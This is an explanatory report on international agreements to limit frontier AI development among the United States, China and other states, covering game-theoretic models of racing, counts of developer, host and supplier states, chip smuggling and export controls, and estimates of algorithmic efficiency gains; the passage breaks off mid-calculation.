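# International AI agreements among a few frontier states, and what happens as more states gain the capability

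## The agreement in question and the states it would need

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. Today's systems can write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Governments, researchers and some of these companies have been discussing whether the countries where the systems are built should agree on rules for building them. Proposals range from an emergency phone line to a worldwide halt. Many supporters of the more ambitious proposals warn that a binding agreement is possible while few countries can build frontier AI, but will stop being possible as more countries learn how.

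A developer makes such a system by training it. The model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, and a program processes enormous quantities of text and other data, nudging the numbers to improve the model's outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

The arithmetic runs on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of multiplications side by side. The standard reference chip is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in real training. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the threshold several governments now use for a frontier system, would need 8,000 H100s for a year or 32,000 for three months. That many chips need a data centre, a building or campus that supplies them with power, cooling and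 fast connections to one another. Much of the hope for an agreement rests on this physical bulk, because a hall with tens of thousands of chips draws as much power as a town and is therefore harder to hide than a program, which anyone can copy in secret.

Capability depends on training methods as well as compute. Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. This improvement in algorithmic efficiency is a continuing problem for any rule that counts FLOP, because the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year.

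### What an agreement could ask

An incident hotline is the least demanding agreement. One government uses it to warn another that an AI system has done something dangerous, such as shutting down a hospital in an accidental cyberattack. The United States and China agreed to set one up in September 2026. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably find technical staff to run the channel.

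Sharing testing practices would require a little more, because governments would have to compare how they check a model, before its release, for abilities such as helping someone design a pathogen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the US and China to exchange such methods, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an account of his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, points to American, Chinese, European and Emirati frameworks that already lean towards testing before release, though it expects some of the tests to stay classified.

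Under a reporting rule, a state would tell the others when a developer on its territory starts a large training run. The rule needs a compute threshold, measured in FLOP, above which it applies. According to the GCSP commentary, a rough consensus is forming around 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP as the threshold for extra scrutiny. A drawback of reporting is that rivals learn how big the next model will be.

A cap forbids training above the threshold. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes conditional limits instead of a permanent one. Governments would agree in advance to slow or pause specified kinds of development if certain warning signs appeared, such as a fast rise in the share of AI research that AI systems do unaided.

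In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting all progress towards superintelligence, AI that is smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to build it safely. They think that could take decades. Their plan, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would ban training above a threshold about a hundred times lower than the one in current laws. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, because models could otherwise keep improving under the ban.

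Further along this range, states have more to gain from cheating, and checking becomes more intrusive. A government that hides an incident from its hotline partner avoids some embarrassment. A government that secretly trains during a halt might emerge with a lead nobody can close, so its rivals will want to see inside its data centres before they stop their own work. Verification, which is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping the rules, is therefore a minor issue for a hotline but nearly the whole problem for a halt.

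In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look nearly identical, and an inspector who could tell them apart would have to see algorithms and data that an adversary could exploit. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and watch. But their plan still starts with giving inspectors continuous physical access to the hardware, which is a lot to ask of two rival powers. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

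### Who would have to take part

The number of states an agreement needs depends on what it requires. A hotline between two governments works whatever a third one does, but the success of a halt depends on what other states do. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would likely take a couple of years. These figures are rough, rest on a public ranking of models, and measure only the distance to the current frontier. How far superintelligence lies beyond that frontier is unknown.

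Developers, the companies and laboratories that train the models, cannot sign a treaty, but any rule would affect them first. Vaynman and Volpe propose including them directly in "AI cartels" of leading states and companies, which would set common standards for keeping military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for access to markets and state resources. Such a cartel would do little to restrict the general race in capabilities.

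A host state has AI developers or their data centres on its territory. The United States and China are the obvious cases, but a country with no frontier company of its own is also a host if a foreign firm trains its models there. A supplier state controls a step in making AI chips that others cannot easily replace. The Netherlands is one because a Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's government is in a similar position because factories there make most of the advanced chips. Suppliers have unusual power because their export bans can affect countries that have signed no agreement.

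A halt also has to bring in the states that could build frontier AI later, or keep them from building it while they remain non-parties. Scher and colleagues expect most of these states to join once the United States and China have agreed, either for security and access to AI infrastructure or under pressure from sanctions. The paper also proposes letting only a small number of states amend the rules, so that they can be changed quickly.

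### Three propositions

The case for acting soon combines three claims:

1. Agreement is achievable while the actors are few.
2. Each added actor makes coordination and verification harder, perhaps combinatorially.
3. Algorithmic efficiency and hardware proliferation (the spread of AI chips, and of the ability to make them) add actors over time.

Any one of these can be false while the other two are true. An agreement among fewer states is easier to write, but even two states may be too many if neither wants to stop. Scher and colleagues believe that their plan would be technically sufficient today, but they concede that the political will for it does not exist.

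If every state insists on checking every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check among n states: one for two states, ten for five and 45 for ten. But states could set up a joint inspectorate that visits all of them, and the work would then grow only in proportion to the number of members. The claim that the work grows combinatorially therefore holds to the extent that states mistrust each other too much to rely on a common inspector.

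*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that gains in algorithms and hardware do not depend on any particular cluster of chips, so a developer could eventually go beyond the current frontier without a big data centre. That seems plausible, but the frontier also moves. A country that can finally afford to reproduce an old model has not joined the group that builds the newest ones. It counts as an additional actor if the agreement is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, but may not if the agreement governs only the frontier.

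The argument for haste needs all three claims. If two states can't agree, there is no opportunity to lose, and if extra actors never arrive or don't make agreement harder, the opportunity remains. Delay may also help. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint without peer review, cites expert statements and opinion polls as signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI, and argues that this makes a moratorium more likely. On that view, delay adds actors to the negotiations but also makes each of them more willing to agree.

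### Two games

Game theorists study whether two states can agree at all by giving each state two choices, restrain or race, and scoring how much it values each of the four possible results. The table below shows a prisoner's dilemma, with numbers from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. State 1's payoff comes first in each cell, and the numbers matter only as a ranking of the results.

| | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
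|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State 1 races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If State 2 restrains, State 1 gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore better whatever the other side does (it is the "dominant" choice), and the same is true for State 2. Both end up with 2 when both could have had 3. A promise doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it even if the other keeps it. This is the popular picture of AI. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong that rejects this picture, sums up the reasoning behind it: if we don't build it then they will, and that would be worse.

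The stag hunt, also called the assurance game, takes its name from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone.

| | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **State 1 races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a stag hunt, each state wants to do whatever the other does. Mutual restraint is stable because neither side gains by leaving it, but mutual racing is stable for the same reason. The obstacle to restraint is doubt about whether the other side will hold back. A treaty therefore has to supply evidence that everyone is complying, which gives each party enough reason to comply. In a prisoner's dilemma, evidence isn't enough. The treaty must also provide for punishing violations, or the parties must value their future dealings too much to risk them.

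Which table fits AI depends on what leaders think racing would bring. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum contend that the 4 for racing alone is too high, because rivals could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres, and they cut it to 3. That only ties it with mutual restraint, so racing still never does worse. A stag hunt requires cooperation to be worth more than racing alone, and they argue that it is, for example because states could work together on safety. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that a race would then invite war between great powers as well as loss of control, so rational states should prefer to hold back together.

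Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out exactly where one game turns into the other. In their model one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, AI that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks. Arriving first is worth A and arriving second is worth B. A cautious country facing a reckless one still arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both suffer a cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

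(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt (they say "coordination game") when the left side is smaller than c. The left side is what a country expects to gain by breaking ranks. Put A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.25, and the gain is 2. With a disaster cost of 1, both countries race. With a cost of 3, mutual restraint can hold. Nobody can measure c, of course, and the model assumes that both governments agree on it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern for two firms that can change speed at any time: low risk leads to racing, high risk to restraint, and in between either can happen.

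In the game Deadlock, which is a worse case than the prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, so there is no agreement to look for. Each round of the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this structure. Over the whole game, though, two careful players earn 59 each, while two reckless players each earn 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin, so mutual caution is better once the risk of ruin passes about 13%. Real states are also unequal. Roussel and colleagues describe a case where the leader pauses out of fear and the less frightened laggard takes the chance to overtake.

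The two sides may see different payoffs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If so, Americans may be planning against a rival that isn't racing. The game can also change with the kind of agreement. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats a capability race as a prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a game in which the players mostly need to pick the same option. The same two governments could therefore easily succeed at shared testing but fail at a cap.

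### Free riders and weakest links

With more than two states, one can stay outside the agreement and free-ride, benefiting from the others' efforts without contributing. If a dozen countries restrain their AI industries and avert a disaster, a thirteenth that did nothing is just as safe and has kept its industry running.

How well this works for the thirteenth country depends on how much harm one racing country can do. Each country's carbon emissions add to a total, so a small defector does little damage. A weakest-link problem is harsher because the least careful actor sets the outcome for everyone, as the lowest stretch of a dike decides whether the land behind it floods. Abraham and colleagues assume in their model that one racing country is enough to expose both countries to the full cost c. Once a rival races, holding back no longer prevents anything, so racing is the best reply to racing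 on both sides of their dividing line. They acknowledge that this assumption could be wrong. If two racers are more dangerous than one, holding back still has some value even when the other country races.

When everyone's safety depends on the least careful state, a state that fears disaster can't free-ride on others' restraint, because its own racing would cause the disaster. But a state that thinks the danger is exaggerated can race while others hold back, and will believe it is gaining an advantage. The states that refuse to join an AI agreement would therefore probably be those that doubt the danger and those desperate enough to gamble. The leading states might respond by working together to keep the technology from spreading. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that accumulating risks, including proliferation, could create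 the conditions for such cooperation.

When the result depends on the weakest link, restraint is harder to sustain among more states. Suppose, in the stag hunt table, that a single racer anywhere spoils the result for everyone who restrained. A state then does better by restraining itself only if it thinks the chance that all the others will hold back is above one in three. If it is 80% sure of each of them, it is 41% sure of four together and just under 33% sure of five. So with the same payoffs and the same trust, restraint makes sense in a group of five states but not in a group of six. The calculation treats every state's choice as independent of the rest, which is doubtful because states watch one another, and a pact between the two largest would change what all the others expect.

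## Who can build frontier AI, and how far the chips have spread

In late 2026, an agreement on frontier AI might need as few as two states or as many as nine, depending on whether one counts the states where the developers work, those that house the machines, or those that make the parts. Counting companies instead of states gives a different number.

Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, describes a race among one or two countries with about three big companies each. That makes about three developers if only the American leaders count, or six if the Chinese companies behind them do too. Alexander mentions these numbers in passing, and it is unclear exactly where the group ends. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) write that the French company Mistral, like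 China's DeepSeek, has built models a little below the frontier at lower cost. They also think that Meta, which had plenty of chips and data, struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers. The six developers are in two states, the United States and China, and France is a third only if "near the frontier" is read generously enough to include Mistral.

This section counts a state as a host if it has at least 8,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Germany qualifies through Jupiter, a public supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips. Malaysia probably qualifies too. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the American research institute Epoch AI, cites a count of some 86,000 Nvidia chips across the sites of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. The Gulf states plan to build on a much larger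 scale. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes American deals made there in May 2025. They cover a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year for the United Arab Emirates, and more than $80 billion of AI investments involving Saudi Arabia. These were plans, and a campus takes years to build.

An AI chip needs a designer, a factory, lithography machines to print its circuits, and very fast memory. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines, and two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the memory. That gives four supplier states, though a longer list would include Japan, which supplies specialised chemicals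 and tools. China has its own designer, Huawei, and its own factories, run by SMIC, but other countries don't yet depend on them.

| What one counts | Number | Which | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers at or near the frontier | 3 to 6 | About three American and three Chinese companies | 2026, Astral Codex Ten |
| Home states of those developers | 2 | United States, China | 2026, Astral Codex Ten |
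| Host states with at least 8,000 H100-class chips | At least 4 | United States, China, Germany, Malaysia | 2025, Abecassis and colleagues; Epoch AI |
| Host states with very large sites on the way | 2 | United Arab Emirates (5 GW planned), Saudi Arabia | May 2025, Egan |
| Supplier states | 4 | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea | 2025, United Nations for Taiwan's 90% |

Some writers doubt that all nine states would need a say. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. The two governments tell the chip companies whom they may supply. Alexander thinks this would be easy because every important factory is in one of the two countries or in a state that depends on them. Egan is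 less sure that dependent states would obey, and reports that even close American allies are calling for computing power from outside the United States.

### Who has the computing power

Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. These shares come from Epoch AI's list of AI supercomputers. The count for October 2025 is 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. H100-equivalents express a mix of chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power.

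Such a list includes only machines that leave public traces, and most chips apparently don't. In its smuggling study, Epoch AI estimates that China had illegally obtained 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. That implies around 22 million worldwide and about 2 million in China. The October count covers about 6% of that world total and about 12% of the Chinese total. Using these larger totals, China has about 9% of the world's computing power rather than 15%. The totals are also uncertain, because they depend on estimates of sales and smuggling. But a treaty based on the shares in the October count would rely on a small and probably unrepresentative sample.

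Counting chips by location also doesn't show who uses them. American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in foreign data centres, with restrictions on certain users and uses. A Chinese company that trained a model in Malaysia would add computing power to China's AI effort without moving chips into China, and would add Malaysia to the list of host states.

*Compute Forecast*, a projection for a scenario about Europe's AI future, puts the United States' share of compute at roughly 70% at the end of the decade, China's at 15% and Europe's at 3–5%. That leaves 10–12% for all other countries, compared with about 5% in the 2025 figures, though the two sets of figures were produced by different methods. The forecast also starts from the AI Futures Project's own projections, so it isn't an independent check on *AI 2040*. It does suggest that chips may spread to more countries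 while the United States and China remain far ahead.

### How far behind the others are

DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two performed about equally well. Egan writes that DeepSeek is widely believed to have had help from OpenAI's know-how. Possible channels include distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and talk at Silicon Valley parties. If she is right, the four-month gap is weak evidence of how long DeepSeek would have needed alone.

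An agreement that slows the leading state may also slow the states following it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, argues that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China as well (interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, for the podcast *80,000 Hours*). His argument is compatible with the six months that Scher and colleagues allow for a Chinese company to catch up, because matching an existing capability is easier than surpassing it.

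The Chinese government seems to accept being behind for now. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production, stay somewhat behind in models meanwhile, and try to win on applications.

Developers elsewhere are further back, and Abecassis and colleagues doubt that any middle-sized country could keep up alone. They project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. They propose that such countries pool their resources, and note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. A partnership that pooled resources would be a third builder, alongside the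 United States and China. Negotiators might treat it as one actor or as a dozen, depending on whether its members had agreed to negotiate jointly.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with enough chips can download and run the models. Abecassis and colleagues write that these open-weight models lag more than six months behind closed ones, but also that some nearly match the frontier in certain capabilities after only three months. Both figures can be right if the shorter one applies only to selected skills. Neither covers models that the leading developers keep to themselves. As of mid-2026, Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public, and Alexander expected open-weight models to match it within 6 to 12 months if trends held.

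Downloading a model's weights lets a country use the model but not build the next one. A ministry in a small state can run the model, adapt it and remove its safeguards, but the download doesn't include the chips or staff needed to train a successor, and usually not the training data either. Each release therefore adds many actors that an agreement on dangers at a fixed level of capability would need to cover, but almost none that an agreement on the frontier would. The line between users and builders isn't perfectly sharp, because, as a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out, new techniques might one day make already downloaded models dangerous.

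*AI 2040* would stop the training of new open-weight models after 2030 but require companies to publish their research, so any company with the same amount of computing power could build a comparable model. It predicts that under this plan about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035. The most detailed plan for a two-state deal would thus deliberately create more competitors. It evidently assumes that an agreement can survive them, and relies on a common ceiling on capability to keep them from racing.

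### How the chips spread

As the number of chips in the world grows, more states may become able to build frontier AI, the states that already build it may gain more hidden capacity, or both.

In March 2025 the most powerful AI supercomputer was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), it cost about $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. If the trends continue, the leading machine of June 2030 will have 2 million chips, draw 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, which very few states could pay. Computing power per watt has also been rising by about 34% a year, and at that rate the machine would have about 140 times the computing power of Colossus.

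As the world's stock of AI chips grows, more states host them, because companies look abroad when they cannot get sites and power quickly at home. In a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that compares the United Arab Emirates, India, Finland, Canada and the United States as locations, speed matters more than any other factor. Doubling the price of electricity would cost an American facility less than a one-year delay would. Building a year faster would move India from fifth place to second. Growth also adds hidden capacity, since if 1% of chips go missing, a tenfold increase in the world's stock means ten times as many missing chips.

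The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts China's output of AI chips at 1–4% of American production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. It expects no Huawei chip to match Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, before the last quarter of 2027. For now, Chinese production doesn't increase the number of states that can build frontier AI, since China already can. But it could give China hidden capacity, because chips made in a Chinese factory for a Chinese buyer don't appear in Nvidia's or TSMC's records. It could also help other states gain the capability later. Egan warns that Chinese investment, including close to $100 billion through a state fund, may eventually produce a second supply chain outside American control, from which other countries could buy.

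**Export controls and licensed sales.** The United States restricted chipmaking equipment for China as early as 2019, began controlling advanced chips in October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to cap chip sales to most countries, but the next administration withdrew the policy. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules for China. China had imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the United States required a licence in April 2025. The United States relented in July, but China then restricted the imports itself.

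Export licences let states obtain chips that stricter controls would deny them. The Emirati deal may make a country with no frontier developer one of the largest hosts of AI chips. China is already a frontier AI state, but chip sales can substantially increase its capacity. The Institute for Progress calculates that access to H200s would let Chinese companies build supercomputers about as powerful as the top American ones, though training would cost roughly 50% more. Licensed chips are at least easier to find later. According to Alexander, in January 2026 the Trump administration attached conditions to a plan to sell certain chips to China, requiring chipmakers to verify the identity of their customers and of their customers' customers.

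**Smuggling.** Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate blends two methods. The first starts outside China and adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have left legitimate channels, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounts allegations that may be false and scales the result up for undetected cases, for a median of 530,000. The second starts inside China and multiplies the number of black-market sellers by the volume each one handles, for a median of 700,000.

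The agreement between the methods is somewhat reassuring, but each relies on thin data. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. In the other, reporters compared Megaspeed's purchases with the chips in its data centres and found fewer than they expected. Nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows anything from 10% to 80%. The Chinese-side method takes its seller numbers from earlier work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), so its rough match with CNAS's results is not independent support. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024,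 but warned that the data was patchy and likely unreliable.

Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is a lot of chips, and nearly all of them add hidden capacity in China, which already builds frontier AI. The same brokers could presumably supply other countries, but the cases Epoch AI lists all concern China.

**Resale of old chips.** A data centre that replaces its chips can sell the old ones, and the original seller's records may not show where they go next. A buyer would pay more for electricity because, at the rate of improvement given above, a four-year-old chip needs about three times as much power as a new one for the same work. A government that can't buy new chips, or wants to hide that it has them, might accept that expense. Resale could therefore spread chips to more states and add to hidden computing capacity, although this inference is based on incentives rather than data on the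 size of the trade. *AI 2040* would require government permission for every resale.

Spreading training over many sites slows it down, because the chips constantly exchange results. Alexander reports that the largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. Even that run used AI chips, which are far better suited to the work than ordinary devices. *AI 2040* estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could borrow unnoticed. If decentralised training improved a thousandfold, it would mostly add hidden capacity, since a state could divide a large project among sites too small to attract attention. It could also let several small states combine their chips, but they could already do so openly by putting them in one building.

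### The 99% and the ten years

Two estimates connected with *AI 2040* suggest that this leakage is manageable for now. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Kokotajlo's argument, report that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that their owners could declare, but they don't show how the figure was derived. Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, estimates that the American and Chinese governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. They would start with the giant sites and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Although the two figures measure slightly different things, the 99% may be Alexander's estimate rounded up.

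Those records do a poor job of tracking smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 3% of the world's stock has been smuggled, twice the share that *AI 2040* expects to remain untraced. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but the count across its sites found only about 86,000.

The 99% estimate may still be right about where chips are, since a smuggled chip may well end up in an ordinary large data centre. Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of such chips, so the owner could declare it if Beijing asked. But the estimate is less convincing as a claim about what American inspectors could confirm if the Chinese government wanted to keep a project secret, which is the case that matters to a treaty between rivals.

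Alexander writes that the United States could be confident of finding at least 98.5% of China's chips, but his figure starts out as a share of all existing chips. On the stock at the end of 2025, 1.5% of China's chips would be about 30,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months. If 1.5% of the world's chips were missing and all of them were in China, they would come to 330,000 H100-equivalents, about a sixth of China's stock, and could finish the same run in nine days. Smuggling gives some reason to fear that the missing chips would be concentrated in one place.

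Alexander's post on Plan A gives separate timelines for secret military training and untrackable compute. A government secretly training a military AI on the hidden 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage, according to the post. Compute would become untrackable once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, because anyone could then hide a few scattered supercomputers. Alexander wants the work finished before that happens, "before a few decades are up". That deadline depends on how quickly compute needs fall, so it could come much earlier if someone found a far more efficient algorithm. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the post, applies the ten-year figure to the wrong risk when it says that the plan assumes a ten-year window before untrackable compute becomes feasible.

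At current growth rates, phones, laptops and other consumer devices, which can't be tracked, will have twice today's computing power in the mid-2030s. *AI 2040* treats that level as the point at which governments may need to limit production or have the chips redesigned so that they can't train AI.

The estimate that a hidden project would need a decade also depends on what everyone else is doing. In the scenario, the project has about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents, or one in 400. The declared projects keep improving with far more hardware, so the secret one falls behind. A full halt would remove that protection. When a commenter suggested dismantling the chip factories instead, the AI Futures Project replied that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under the AI Futures Project's own plan but might gain one if the factories were dismantled.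 By 2040, such a project could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else had stood still. The commenter thought that most of the chips would break after about five years and that spies would probably find the project. The AI Futures Project didn't think the outcome was obvious either way. Supporters of a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose would need their own estimate of how long a secret project would take.

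## Algorithmic efficiency and the compute a newcomer needs

A country with too few chips to build frontier AI can buy more or wait. Training methods keep improving, so the compute needed for any fixed level of capability keeps falling, and at some point the chips the country already owns will be enough. Estimates of how fast the compute requirement falls range from almost nothing to 60-fold a year. Depending on which estimate is right, a compute threshold might stay useful for decades or for little more than a year.

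The term "algorithmic efficiency" is slightly misleading because some of the gain comes from better training data. Anson Ho, who reviews the estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), suspects that data accounts for most of the gain.

### How researchers measure it

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to retrain old models. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 with 15 image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on the performance target. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms look unimportant. When the target is so hard that early models might never reach it, nearly all the progress appears to come from algorithms.

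A second method fits a formula to the historical record. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, starts from a scaling law for a model's prediction error L:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that remains however large N and D are. The other letters are constants. The paper treats better methods as if they made N and D larger by a fixed percentage each year, then finds the percentages that best fit the data. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given error fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. The estimate assumes that all developers at a given date have equally good methods, an assumption Ho now calls clearly false. He also reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true rate could be far slower.

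Prediction error says little about what a model can do, so a later paper uses test scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score C, and relate it to training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation use the same methods. The average is 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the estimate of k uses only twelve Llama models. Taken separately, the three generations give central estimates of 4, 5 and 20 for the yearly factor, and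 the full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the proposal for a halt, used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, he found the model that reached it with the least compute at each date and drew a line through those points. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average weighted by his own judgement of the data gives a fall of about 60-fold. The individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold, which casts doubt on the estimates. One reason for the spread is that the first model to reach a level may have used far more compute than necessary. xAI's Grok 3 was the first in the data to reach one level, and about a week later Anthropic matched it with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. The method counts that difference as a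 week's progress, although training had not become ten times more efficient in that time.

Still, a comparison of two good models from one company supports a high estimate of efficiency gains. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B came seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, a gain of around 40-fold a year. Scher's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A commenter who thought his method unreliable agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress.

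### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, meaning how quickly others can reproduce a capability that someone has already reached. Followers know the goal is possible, may know how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models trained on such outputs, to isolate what the final training run contributes. The 2024 paper also covers an earlier period and leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason at length. Catch-up seems the better measure for an agreement concerned with newcomers, because a newcomer will use whatever help it can get.

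*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical blog post, counts only improvements to the learning algorithm itself. Its author thinks these have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The author admits to having no experience of training language models. The post checks the estimate against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 for $73 instead of roughly $43,000. The author guesses that this 600-fold saving over seven years combines 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from better use of the chips and 8× from better data.

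A newcomer benefits from all four. The breakdown matters more to a government trying to stop the process, because a ban on new algorithms would leave the savings from hardware and data in place.

Ho's best guess in his 2026 review is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), still found that sources disagreed by an order of magnitude.

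### Sixteen chips

The plan from Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored data centres. In 2025 that many cost about $500,000. At 40% of their theoretical speed, they can do about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. Suppose some dangerous capability costs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The 16 chips fall short by a factor of 500, and if efficiency rises g-fold each year, the gap closes in

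ln 500 / ln g years.

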